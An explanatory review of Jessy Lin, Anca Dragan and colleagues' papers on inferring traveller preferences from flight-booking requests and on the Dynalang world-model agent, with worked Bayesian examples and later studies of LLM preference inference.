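# Anca Dragan's research on inferring rewards and world models from language

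## What the two papers ask and the ideas they build on

Anca Dragan is a computer scientist who studies how machines can work out what people want. With Jessy Lin and other colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, she wrote two papers on what a machine can learn from the ordinary sentences people say to it. Two examples are central to the argument. In the first, a traveller looking at a list of flights tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The traveller is choosing a flight, but may also be revealing a lasting preference for JetBlue. In the second, someone at home tells a household robot, "I put the bowls away." This is a report rather than a request, and the right response depends on what the robot is doing. If it is cleaning up, it should move on to the next chore, but if it is serving dinner, it should fetch the bowls.

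The usual way to build such a machine is instruction following, which maps a command to the action it asks for in the present situation. For the traveller, this works once. The assistant books the flight but retains nothing from the command, so it has no basis for choosing JetBlue next month, when the list of flights is different. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, set out to recover that information. For the bowls, the mapping itself is unclear, since the same five words call for different actions on different days. Lin, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Model the World With Language*, suspect that this makes it hard to learn a direct mapping from varied language to good actions, because the two may correlate only weakly. Even if they are right, a large enough network with enough training might still learn how the right action depends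 on the task.

Jessy Lin, Daniel Fried, Dan Klein and Dragan published the 2022 paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), in Dublin that May. The other paper introduces Dynalang, an agent that learns what language means by using it to predict what comes next. Lin, Yuqing Du, Olivia Watkins, Danijar Hafner, Pieter Abbeel, Klein and Dragan first posted that paper in 2023 and published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2024. Lin is first author of both papers and Dragan is last, so the results are the teams' work. Dragan presented the flight work herself in an invited talk at InterNLP, a 2022 workshop on interactive learning for language processing. The talk's abstract, *Learning human preferences from language* (Dragan, 2022), closely follows the 2022 paper's abstract and also mentions JetBlue.

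The papers differ in what the machine has to learn. In the flight paper, it has to infer what the traveller likes. Dynalang gets its reward from the environment, as a number at every step, and has to learn how words relate to the world. So the background has two parts, one on inferring preferences and one on learning to predict.

### Working back from a choice to a preference

A reward function scores outcomes by how well they suit a person or a task. For flights, it can be a list of weights, such as plus 1 for JetBlue and minus 0.5 for each stop, and a flight's score is the sum of the weights that apply to it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and the machine searches for actions that score well. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine observes someone's actions and infers the reward function behind them.

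Several reward functions can explain the same action. If a traveller books the JetBlue flight and it is also the most expensive one on the list, they may love JetBlue, or they may think a high price means a comfortable seat. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, treat this as a fundamental problem of IRL. As remedies, they mention letting the machine ask questions or assuming that the person is actively trying to teach it.

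*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates how much a single choice can reveal about a reward function. A robot can reach its goal by crossing a rug or by going around it, and a person who sees both paths prefers the one around. This choice rules out every reward function on which crossing the rug is good. It doesn't show whether reaching the goal is good, because both paths end there.

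People also make poor choices now and then, so a method that treated each choice as strictly the best available would draw false conclusions from slips. The common repair is a noisy-choice rule, which researchers also call Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. Jeon and colleagues justify this rule by supposing we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average. The distribution that adds no further assumption (the one with maximum entropy) then has exactly this form, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

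Bayes' rule then lets us use the formula to infer rewards from choices. The probability of a reward function after seeing a choice is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability that someone with that reward function would have made the choice. The posterior is the set of probabilities given to the possible reward functions after the evidence so far.

In a made-up example, a traveller chooses among three flights, of which JetBlue's is the most expensive. The traveller cares only about flying JetBlue, only about buying the most expensive ticket, or only about buying the cheapest. Each of these hypotheses starts with a probability of one third and gives a reward of 1 to the flight that fits it and 0 to the others. The traveller books JetBlue. At β = 1, that booking had a 58% chance under both the JetBlue and expensive-ticket hypotheses, and 21% under the cheap-ticket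 one, so the posterior probabilities are 42%, 42% and 16%. Raising β to 3 lowers the cheap-ticket hypothesis to 2%, but the other two are still tied. They stay tied at any value of β, even after a hundred more JetBlue bookings, if JetBlue is the most expensive each time.

### What the wording adds

Lin and colleagues build the 2022 paper on the observation that the traveller said "the JetBlue flight" when they could have said "the expensive flight". In the example with β = 1, someone who cares about JetBlue might mention the airline four times out of five and the price otherwise. Someone who likes expensive tickets might do the reverse, and the bargain hunter might be equally likely to use either phrase. Under these assumptions, the traveller's words raise the probability of the JetBlue hypothesis from 42% to 68% and lower that of the expensive-ticket hypothesis to 17%. The cheap-ticket hypothesis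 stays at 16%. It should not be ruled out, because a person can prefer low prices and still pay more for a favourite airline, so one request for an expensive JetBlue flight is weak evidence about their price preference.

That calculation depends on the "four times out of five", which was assumed without justification. A theory of how speakers choose their words has to supply that figure. Pragmatic inference means working out what a speaker means by asking why they chose these words over others, and its standard mathematical account is the Rational Speech Acts (RSA) framework. Sumers and colleagues explain the framework with an example. Alice says, "I ate some of the cookies," and Bob takes her to mean some but not all, although "some" would be literally true if she had eaten every one.

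RSA models this inference in three layers. The bottom layer is an imaginary literal listener who knows only dictionary meanings, so "some" fits any number above zero. The middle layer is a speaker, Alice, who favors the utterance most likely to give the literal listener the right idea. Her choice is noisy, and she picks each utterance with probability proportional to exp(β × how useful it is). The top layer is Bob, who applies Bayes' rule to Alice's choice to infer what she meant. If she had eaten them all, "all" would have been more useful, so Bob infers from "some" that she probably left some.

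This uses the same mathematics as IRL, with utterances in place of flights. Jeon and colleagues point out that if a robot treats an instruction as a noisy choice from a set of possible instructions, the inference is equivalent to RSA. Their example is "Do not go into the water." A robot could obey this literally by standing still forever, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

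Bob's inference is reliable only if he is right about how Alice chooses her words. If she habitually says "some" for any amount, or if "all" never occurred to her, he will be confidently wrong. A flight-booking assistant that infers preferences from wording runs the same risk with every traveller who speaks differently from the people it learned from.

### Learning to act, with and without a world model

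In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, the part that chooses actions. The simplest methods, called model-free, make rewarded actions more likely without learning to predict what an action will lead to. An engineer can add language by feeding the policy sentences along with camera images, which makes it a language-conditioned policy. Such a policy can learn about a sentence like "I put the bowls away" only from reward, which may be a single number at the end of a long task.

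A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. Whether the task is cleaning or serving dinner, the sentence about the bowls helps the agent predict that they will be in the cabinet when the door opens. The agent then decides separately how to act on that prediction. Dynalang separates prediction from action in this way and builds on DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Hafner is also an author of the Dynalang paper.

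DreamerV3 works in a cycle:

1. **Compress.** An encoder network turns the current observation, such as a video frame, into a short code. A decoder has to rebuild the frame from that code and a running memory of what came before, which pushes the encoder to keep the useful detail.
2. **Predict.** A second network takes the memory, the last code and the last action, and predicts the next code before the next frame arrives. Training shrinks the gap between the prediction and the code that the encoder then produces. Further outputs predict the reward and whether the episode will continue.
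3. **Imagine.** Starting from stored experience, the world model rolls forward through its own predicted codes while the policy picks the actions. The policy trains entirely on these imagined sequences. They are short, with a horizon of 16 steps, so another network, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after they end.

Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting in the real environment and storing what happens, and all the networks continue to train together. To act, the agent doesn't plan ahead step by step but samples an action from the policy, which has already been trained on imagined experience.

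If training rewarded only predictability, the encoder could discard everything, because an empty code is perfectly predictable. Training the model to rebuild the frame counteracts this, and Hafner and colleagues also switch off the pressure for predictability once the gap falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). With one fixed configuration, the algorithm outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. These results made it a reasonable base for the Dynalang team, who wanted to vary the words in their experiment and leave the learning algorithm mostly unchanged.

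### Earlier work on rewards and language

Others had already linked commands to rewards. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, learned from demonstrations of commands being carried out, and their model transferred to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, used a neural network that took in images from simulated houses. In houses absent from training, the learned rewards led to success on 36% of tasks, compared with 9% for a policy that copied optimal actions. The 36% result relied on a planner with full knowledge of the house. When a standard reinforcement learning algorithm pursued the learned reward instead, success was 15% at best. Both teams inferred the reward through actions, which suits a complete command like "go to the fruit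 bowl" but discards the information in the speaker's choice of words when the phrase is "the JetBlue flight".

Jeon and colleagues had meanwhile widened the evidence to almost anything a person does, including shoving a robot aside or switching it off. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player coached the other by chat. Coaches praised or criticised in 63% of episodes and described what was valuable in 34%. They said what the learner should have done in only 6%, partly because the right move was awkward to put into words. Sumers and colleagues asked in their 2022 paper when a helpful speaker should instruct and when to describe. In their simulations, instructions worked better when the listener would act once under supervision, and descriptions worked better when it would have to act alone for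 longer. They modelled each utterance as one or the other, whereas the flight paper is about requests that partly instruct and partly describe.

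## How the 2022 model infers preferences from a request

When a traveller asks a booking assistant for a flight instead of clicking on one, the assistant has only the request to interpret. Lin and colleagues use a single model of how people choose their words to infer both which flight the traveller wants and the preferences behind that choice.

### The listener and the speaker

The listener is the part of the model that draws conclusions about the traveller:

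p(θ | u, M) ∝ p(u | θ, M) × p(θ | M)

Here θ (theta) stands for the traveller's preferences, u for the utterance and M for the flights on offer. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results for all the candidate θs still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The last term is the probability of θ before the request. The middle term is harder to supply. It is the probability that someone with preferences θ, looking at these flights, would say u, and it comes from a second formula, the speaker:

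p(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ)

The p_action term describes a traveller who wants one of these flights and picks words that point to it. The p_reward term describes a traveller who says what they like in general, so M doesn't appear in it. The number α (alpha), which Lin and colleagues call the speaker's "nearsightedness", is between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight each term gets. At α = 1 the traveller cares only about today's booking, which gives the action-only model. At α = 0 they speak only to help with later bookings, which gives the reward-only model. The full model uses α = 0.5.

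The assistant can't be sure which flight the traveller has in mind, so p_action adds up the possibilities:

p_action(u | θ, M) = sum over flights ξ of p_refer(u | ξ, M) × p_opt(ξ | θ, M)

For each flight ξ, p_opt is the probability that someone with preferences θ would want it, according to the noisy-choice rule. The other factor, p_refer, is the probability that the person would use the words u to refer to it. The model computes p_refer by inverting an ordinary instruction follower, which serves as the literal listener of the Rational Speech Acts framework. The more likely the follower is to choose the right flight given a phrase, the more likely the speaker is to use that phrase.

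The posterior after each request becomes the prior for the next one. The flights change but θ stays the same, so evidence from different lists accumulates.

### Two requests for JetBlue

The three possible travellers from the earlier example show how the two terms combine, again with invented numbers. A likes JetBlue, B likes expensive flights and C likes cheap ones, and all three are equally likely at first. The list has an expensive JetBlue flight and two cheap flights on other airlines. The traveller can ask for "the JetBlue flight", "the expensive flight" or "the cheap flight", and asks for the first.

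A and B both want the JetBlue flight, and two of the three phrases identify it, so p_action is 0.5 for both A and B. C wants one of the other flights and would never refer to this one. For p_reward, suppose A describes their tastes as "JetBlue" 80% of the time and the others do so 10% of the time.

For the second request, the list has a cheap JetBlue flight and two expensive ones on other airlines, and the traveller repeats the phrase. Now A and C want the JetBlue flight, but B doesn't.

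| | A (JetBlue) | B (expensive) | C (cheap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request: p_action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First request: p_reward | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speaker probability at α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Posterior after one request** | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Second request: p_action | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second request: p_reward | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speaker probability at α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
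| **Posterior after two requests** | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With p_action alone, A and B would be tied at 50% after the first request, and A would be certain after the second. With p_reward alone, A would have 80% and then 97%. The full model ends up less sure than either because each time it allows that the phrase may have been of the other kind. It also never rules anyone out because of one term alone. If C had asked for JetBlue by mistake the first time, p_action alone would have eliminated C permanently.

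The second list matters because it separates JetBlue from high prices. If it had looked like the first, p_action alone would have left A and B tied, just as repeated bookings would. The full model would have given A 82% and B 17%. The reward-only figure would still have been 97%, since p_reward doesn't depend on the flights.

### Building the two parts

The real system replaces the invented numbers with neural networks. The instruction follower, which Lin and colleagues call the base listener, uses BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, to turn the utterance into a vector. A small network turns each flight into another vector. The better the two vectors match, as measured by their inner product, the more probable the flight. The base speaker, which supplies p_reward, works the same way but matches utterances with preferences instead of flights.

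The team sets β, the reliability number in the noisy-choice rule, to infinity, which assumes that the traveller always has their best flight in mind and reduces the sum in p_action to a single term. The assumption suits FlightPref, the game that supplied the data, because its users described the best flight under preferences the game had given them. It suits real travellers less well, since they can misread a fare. The model still tolerates some error because its networks give even an odd phrase a small probability, rather than the exact zeros of the example above.

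The base speaker is hard to train because nobody has labelled which utterances describe preferences and which just point to a flight. For example, "i like the flight that is $64" is nearly impossible to predict from someone's preferences alone. Lin and colleagues therefore also train a second speaker, which is given the best flight instead of the preferences. They treat each utterance as coming from one of the two speakers, without knowing which, and maximise the weighted sum of the two probabilities. If the flight explains an utterance well, that utterance has little influence on the base speaker. The weight is also learned, which gives an estimate of how often people describe their preferences, but the full model still uses α = 0.5 for every update. The second speaker is not used after training, because inverting the instruction follower to predict utterances from flights worked better.

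The small dataset is also a problem. The preference speaker learns to score the true utterance above the alternatives in a batch of 32 examples, but random alternatives may differ from it in many ways unrelated to airlines. So the team adds up to four hard negatives, which are wrong answers that look almost right. Each is a copy of the true utterance with a small change, such as "jetblue" to "delta", so the network has to use the airline name to reject it.

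The last step is to compute the posterior over θ, which in the game consists of eight weights with five possible values each, or 390,625 combinations. The program uses importance sampling. It draws a sample of candidate θs and weights each one by how probable it makes the traveller's words. It then takes the weighted average of the candidates and picks the flight that scores best under that average. Because a flight's score is a weighted sum of its features, this is also the flight with the highest expected score under the posterior. But the average doesn't show how uncertain the assistant is. The assistant would need a measure of that uncertainty to decide when to ask a question, which Lin and colleagues leave to future work.

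### How far the assumptions hold

In the worked example, α = 0.9 would give B, who likes expensive flights, a probability of 46% after the first request, and α = 0.1 would give 14%. So the conclusion depends heavily on α, which nobody has measured for this traveller. With α fixed at 0.5, the balance between pointing and describing tastes can still vary. If B says "the JetBlue flight", pointing accounts for 0.25 of the 0.30 probability, while for A it accounts for 0.25 of the 0.65. But the model can't learn that a particular traveller usually describes their tastes, so α is still 0.5 after five such requests.

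In an experiment, Sumers and colleagues asked people to advise tourists on picking mushrooms and varied how many more patches each tourist would visit. The 99 participants whose data they kept mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch left and descriptions when there were more, and 96 of them used both. The researchers then inferred what was valuable from these messages and scored the result by the average reward it would earn in future patches. A listener that assumed a fixed number of patches scored 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the number. One that inferred the number from each message scored 0.94, slightly better than a listener that knew the true number (0.93), because people didn't follow the theory exactly. These results favour inferring the number of patches, which plays a similar role to α but is not the same quantity. Participants chose their messages from menus, so free-form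 speech could be harder to interpret.

Lin and colleagues give "i like the cheap jetblue flight" as an example that their model doesn't resolve. The speaker may like JetBlue, or may want a cheap flight and be using "jetblue" to identify which of the two on the list they mean. A later list on which JetBlue is expensive would help distinguish the two readings, as would knowing how this person usually talks. The authors suggest adjusting α to the utterance or the user.

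The model assumes linear preferences, so it can't represent a preference that depends on a condition. Users expressed such preferences even in the game, where everyone's preferences were linear. One wrote "i prefer delta if affordable and low layovers". With fixed weights, Delta adds the same value to a cheap flight as to an expensive one. The model can represent a trade-off between airline and price, but not a traveller who cares about the airline only below a certain fare.

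The model assumes that a person's preferences don't change. Its posterior accumulates evidence from every request, and old requests count as much as new ones. That works for a short game with one assigned set of preferences. But if a traveller pays for some trips and an employer pays for the others, the model would treat all the trips as evidence of a single set of preferences, and the traveller would seem inconsistent.

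The model treats utterances as independent, so each request counts as fresh evidence about θ. But people repeat themselves, and the team noticed that users kept mentioning the same prominent features. In the worked example, the reward-only figure rises from 80% to 97% entirely because the traveller repeats the same phrase. If the traveller says "JetBlue" out of habit, the second mention adds very little evidence.

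The model calculates how probable an utterance is relative to other things the traveller might have said. It takes these alternatives from a fixed list of short utterances in the training data, around eight words at most and with no digits. So when a traveller says "the cheap one", the calculation ignores the possibility that they could have named the price, although real users did. The list also excludes long explanations, which reveal the most about preferences.

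### Using large language models instead

Later researchers have used large language models (LLMs) for much of this work, which can interpret free-form sentences without training on a new dataset. Two papers from the same lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both first posted in November 2025, use LLMs this way for robots that also learn from people's movements.

In the first, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let a driver correct a semi-autonomous car by turning the wheel while saying something like "Stay away from the cones!" They argue that modelling directly how people produce such sentences "is not feasible". They use two calls to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, instead. The first call marks which features of the driving the sentence is about, such as distance from cones or speed. The second proposes a change μ in the weight of each feature and gives a confidence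 between 0 and 1. The system treats μ as a noisy measurement of the gap between the driver's preferences and the robot's current estimate, and updates each weight by this rule:

change in weight = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the driver's steering changed the feature. σ² is the uncertainty of the language reading, which falls as confidence rises, and Λ is the resistance to change, which is very high for features that the first call didn't mark. With the authors' example settings, steering and language get equal weight at a confidence of 0.5, and language gets about 99% of the weight at 0.9. The result therefore depends on GPT-4o's confidence being well calibrated, which the authors list as an untested assumption.

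According to its abstract, QuickLAP reduces error by over 70%. In the detailed driving results, its error was 70% and 87% lower than that of learning from steering alone in the two simpler scenes, but only 23% and 35% lower in the two with other cars. In simulation, a version that updated from language alone did about as well as the full one, though GPT-4o was still given information about what the steering had changed. But in a study with 15 non-experts, the full version had significantly lower error. Real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to none of the robot's features, so the evidence then had to come from the steering.

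*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language to identify which parts of a scene matter in a demonstration. For example, a person guides a robot arm past a laptop and says "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, and training penalises the reward function if random changes to the other numbers alter its output. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked poorly when GPT-4o made the selection, because a wrong deletion removes information the robot needs. Using the penalty instead was more robust to such mistakes, and the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than conditioning the reward on language alone.

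If the person says only "Stay away", another model, GPT-5, compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes commands the person might have meant. Its proposals included the right command 76.4% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test used artificially shortened commands and only six simple preferences, each about a single object.

Earlier work suggests that modeling the sentence directly is feasible. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) had already done something close to it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. Their system generates a plan for each possible goal, picks a few actions from the plan that a person might mention, and uses an LLM to score how likely the sentence is given those actions. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2024), including QuickLAP co-author Andreea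 Bobu, prompt an LLM to role-play a person with a given goal and read off the probability it assigns to the actual sentence. An LLM can assign a probability to any sentence, so neither method needs a fixed list of phrases. Ma and colleagues also include a role-played person with no stated goal, and if that person explains the sentence best, the system proposes new goals. The 2022 model has no comparable way to detect that its eight features have missed something.

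"Not feasible" is too strong, at least when there are few enough goals to score one by one. Proposing a single change is more practical in QuickLAP because its weights can take any value and the driver is waiting for the car to respond. The evidence for role-playing is also weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues used LLMs to play the human users too, and an LLM may be much better at predicting another LLM's wording than a traveller's.

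The two MIT methods also have an advantage over the flight assistant because they use the person's actions as well as their words. Lin and colleagues note that a booking site could get the same benefit by letting users click on the flight they want. Even then, for the cheap JetBlue flight, an LLM asked which features matter would probably mark both price and airline, and the assistant still couldn't determine whether the traveller likes JetBlue.

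## How well the preference model works, and later flight-booking tests

To check whether a model has inferred the right preferences, researchers need to know them. Real travellers can't state the exact weight they give to each feature of a flight, so Lin and colleagues assigned preferences to people and had them play a booking game called FlightPref.

### The FlightPref game

The team recruited workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paired them at random. In each pair, one worker played a customer booking flights for business meetings, and the other played a new personal assistant. Only the customer saw the assigned preferences, which were eight weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for features such as airline, price and number of stops.

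Each game had six rounds. In each round, both players saw three new flights, one of which was best under the customer's weights. In the first round, the customer described that flight in their own words. After that, the assistant could choose a flight unaided or ask for another description. The pair gained 25 points for a correct choice, lost 100 for a wrong one and lost 20 when the assistant asked for help. Workers earned a bonus of 20 cents for every 25 points.

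These rules gave customers a reason to say things that would help in later rounds as well as the current one. So did the instructions, which told customers to hope that the assistant would learn their tastes over time. A traveller who only wants to book one flight has less reason to explain their tastes, so people may reveal less in an ordinary request than they did in the game.

The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games, or about three per game. Lin and colleagues kept the 91 games with the highest scores for evaluation and trained on the others. This favours pairs who communicated clearly, so accuracy would probably be lower for typical customers.

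### Accuracy on new flights

In the evaluation, the model takes the assistant's place in a recorded game and updates its posterior after each utterance. To measure held-out accuracy, the team then generates 1,000 random sets of three flights and counts how often the inferred preferences correctly identify the customer's best option. Random guessing would score one third.

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
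|---|---|
| Action-only model | 52.8% |
| Reward-only model | 57.8% |
| Full model | 59.1% |
| Better of action-only and reward-only, chosen each round with hindsight | 62.9% |
| Two of the eight weights known exactly | 51.5% |
| Three weights known exactly | 60.2% |
| Four weights known exactly | 64.7% |

The full model does nearly as well as a method that knows three randomly chosen weights exactly and nothing about the other five. It performs well above chance but still picks the wrong flight about two times in five.

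The full model beats the action-only model by 6.3 points, which the paper reports as a 12% relative improvement. But 5.0 of those points come from reading the words as descriptions of preferences, which the reward-only model already does. Combining the two kinds of evidence adds only 1.3 points. That gain is statistically significant over all rounds together, but when the team split the results by number of utterances, it was significant only at five or more. There were fewer than 25 cases each with five and six utterances, so the evidence for combining the two is fairly limited.

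Words help most at the start because people tend to mention the features they care about most. The flight they want is less informative at that point, since many sets of weights would favour it. Later, customers repeat themselves, while each new list of flights tests a different trade-off. In one round from the data, the customer's words gave evidence about price and stops, and the flight they wanted suggested that they liked to arrive late, which they hadn't mentioned. Lin and colleagues suggest that actions could matter more in complex settings, where people find it hard to put exact trade-offs into words.

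The two simpler models also succeed on different utterances. The action-only model was 37 points more accurate than the reward-only one on "the cheaper the better". The reward-only model led by 52 points on a long message that began "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" The first result is odd because "the cheaper the better" describes a preference and doesn't point to a particular flight. The difference seems to depend on how much the person mentions. A system that relied more on the words whenever they expressed a preference would get the first example wrong.

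Choosing the better of the two models in every round would raise accuracy to 62.9%. The authors take this as a sign that the evidence could be combined better. But that figure depends on knowing the customer's true preferences. An assistant would have to choose using only the utterance and the customer's past behaviour, which may not contain enough information.

Identifying the requested flight more reliably is a clearer way to improve the model. The base listener, which matches words to flights, picks the right one 74% of the time. In the other rounds, the model can infer the customer's preferences from the wrong flight. When the team skipped updates in those rounds, the full model's lead over the reward-only model after six utterances grew from about 2 points to 6. Skipping them also requires knowing the right answer, which a click would supply.

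Lin and colleagues also tested whether modelling how speakers choose their words helps. They tried two methods that infer preferences directly from an utterance, without calculating how likely each customer would be to say it. These scored 53.6% and 52.7%. The paper's table compares them with the full model, which scored 59.1%, but the text describes a comparison with the reward-only model, which scored 57.8%. If the direct methods use only the words, as the text implies, the fair comparison is with the reward-only model. Modelling the speaker then adds 4 to 5 percentage points, a little less than the 5 to 6 that Lin and colleagues report.

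### Language models that see only choices

The game assigned weights at random, so a customer was as likely to want an expensive flight as a cheap one. It also didn't show how the more general language models that followed would handle the task. Qiu, Sha and colleagues addressed both points in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026, first posted in 2025). They adapted the flight task but removed the customer's words. In each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. This tests inference from actions alone, with no doubt about which flight the user wanted.

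Each flight has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The researchers simulate 624 users, one for every combination of five possible weights on each feature, except the user who is indifferent to all four. Each user interacts with the assistant for five rounds. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights.

For comparison, they built a Bayesian assistant that starts with all 624 users equally likely and rules out those who would have chosen differently. It reached 58% accuracy after one round and 81% after five. These figures can't be compared with the 59.1% in the 2022 paper, because this task has half as many features and the assistant sees the user's choices directly.

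Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after both the first and fifth rounds. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model, reached 51%. People playing the assistant for 48 of the simulated users reached 47%. Neither asking Gemma to reason step by step nor extending the interaction to 30 rounds made much difference.

The researchers also gave Gemma a description of the preferences that the Bayesian assistant had inferred. Gemma's accuracy rose only to 38%, so it had trouble applying preferences to a list of flights as well as inferring them. Its accuracy was higher, at 48%, when it rated the user's preferences from 1 to 5 without that description and a separate program used the ratings to choose a flight.

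Qiu and colleagues then trained the model further on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the correct flight. In the other, the examples contained the Bayesian assistant's guesses, including its mistakes.

| Gemma 2 9B, accuracy in the final round | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 37% | 37% | 54% |
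| Trained on correct flight choices | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The model learns better from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from correct answers. In the first rounds, the correct answer depends on preferences the assistant has had no chance to learn, so the model can't learn a rule that predicts it. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends only on the choices so far, which the model can also see. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that the model learns from the guesses to stay uncertain until it has more evidence. They found the same ordering with two other small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

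The training conversations covered all 624 users, so the 76% measures performance on new flights, not on new kinds of traveller. The other two tasks are therefore a better test of how well the skill transfers. The hotel task is the easier one, since hotels, like flights, have four weighted features. Shopping is harder because it uses descriptions of real products, and a model trained directly on shopping data did better than the ones trained on flights.

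In another test, 500 people rated their own preferences and then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. The Bayesian assistant and the models trained on the example conversations did worse than they had with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences. Some of those choices may have been careless, but four ratings may also be a poor description of what a person wants.

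The original language models, by contrast, did well with these people from the first round but didn't improve as they saw more choices. Many people want similar things, so a model can score well without learning anything about the individual. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a Google Research post on the study, gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. An assistant like that would keep disappointing a traveller who would pay more for a short flight.

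With human users, the models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses were more accurate than the Bayesian assistant. A likely reason is that the assistant assumes people always choose perfectly, so a single mistake permanently rules out the person's true preferences. An assistant using the noisy-choice rule would be a fairer comparison for the language models.

### What the training changed inside the models

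In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of inconsistent choices by replacing some of the simulated users' choices with random ones. One random choice lowered the Bayesian assistant's final accuracy from 81% to 68%, and three lowered it to 42%.

They mainly wanted to know why the two kinds of training gave different results. The version of Gemma 2 9B trained on guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. They then looked for the assistant's posterior inside the networks, using simple linear read-outs called probes. The probes recovered an approximation of it from the middle layers (about 15 to 25 of 42). The approximation was closer in the model trained on guesses, and the probes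 recovered far less from the original Gemma.

A network can contain information without using it, so the researchers also edited the models' internal states. They averaged the states from 500 examples that shared a likely preference, such as low prices, and blended the average into the middle layers during a new conversation. They checked whether the recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have, and stayed the same otherwise. A model unaffected by the edit would score about 50%. The model trained on guesses scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%. However, the researchers had selected the layers to suit the first model, which may make the second look less responsive than it is.

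Another comparison supports the same conclusion. When a program chose flights using the preferences that the probes recovered from the model trained on guesses, it agreed with the Bayesian assistant 86% of the time, only 2 percentage points more than the model's own recommendations did. With preferences recovered from the model trained on correct answers, the program agreed 78% of the time, 9 points more than that model's recommendations. So the model trained on correct answers had information about the user that it wasn't fully using to recommend flights.

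### Stronger models and the original utterances

The models in these training experiments have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, so Gemma's 37% is weak evidence of how they would do. Qiu and colleagues ask whether their training would still help models that reason in words before answering.

Results on other tasks suggest that such reasoning helps. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the newer Gemma 4 31B calculated the exact posterior in a simple problem when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it identified the most probable hypothesis but gave the wrong probabilities. On a harder problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the reference answer when it could also use code. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models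 were better at accumulating the evidence, and their updates occasionally matched the exact posterior.

None of this tests the words that customers used in FlightPref. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) comes closer. In it, language models chose among flights and other options, with or without a user's statement of what they wanted. The statement helped a Llama model on all four datasets under one selection method, and generally under the other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, the benefit was mostly unclear, though visible on one flight dataset. But a statement written to explain someone's preferences is easier to interpret than "the JetBlue flight", which only implies a preference.

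No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test current models on the original FlightPref utterances. Researchers could easily do this by giving a model the flights and the customer's choices, with and without the customer's words, and comparing its accuracy on new flights. The difference would show how much the wording adds when the model already has the customer's choices.

### Learning to ask

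In the FlightPref game, an assistant can ask for help when it is unsure. The 2022 model doesn't decide whether to ask, because the experiments replay recorded utterances. Under the game's scoring, an assistant with 59.1% accuracy that always guessed would lose about 26 points per round on average, while asking would lose 20. On those points alone, guessing is better only when the assistant is more than 64% sure.

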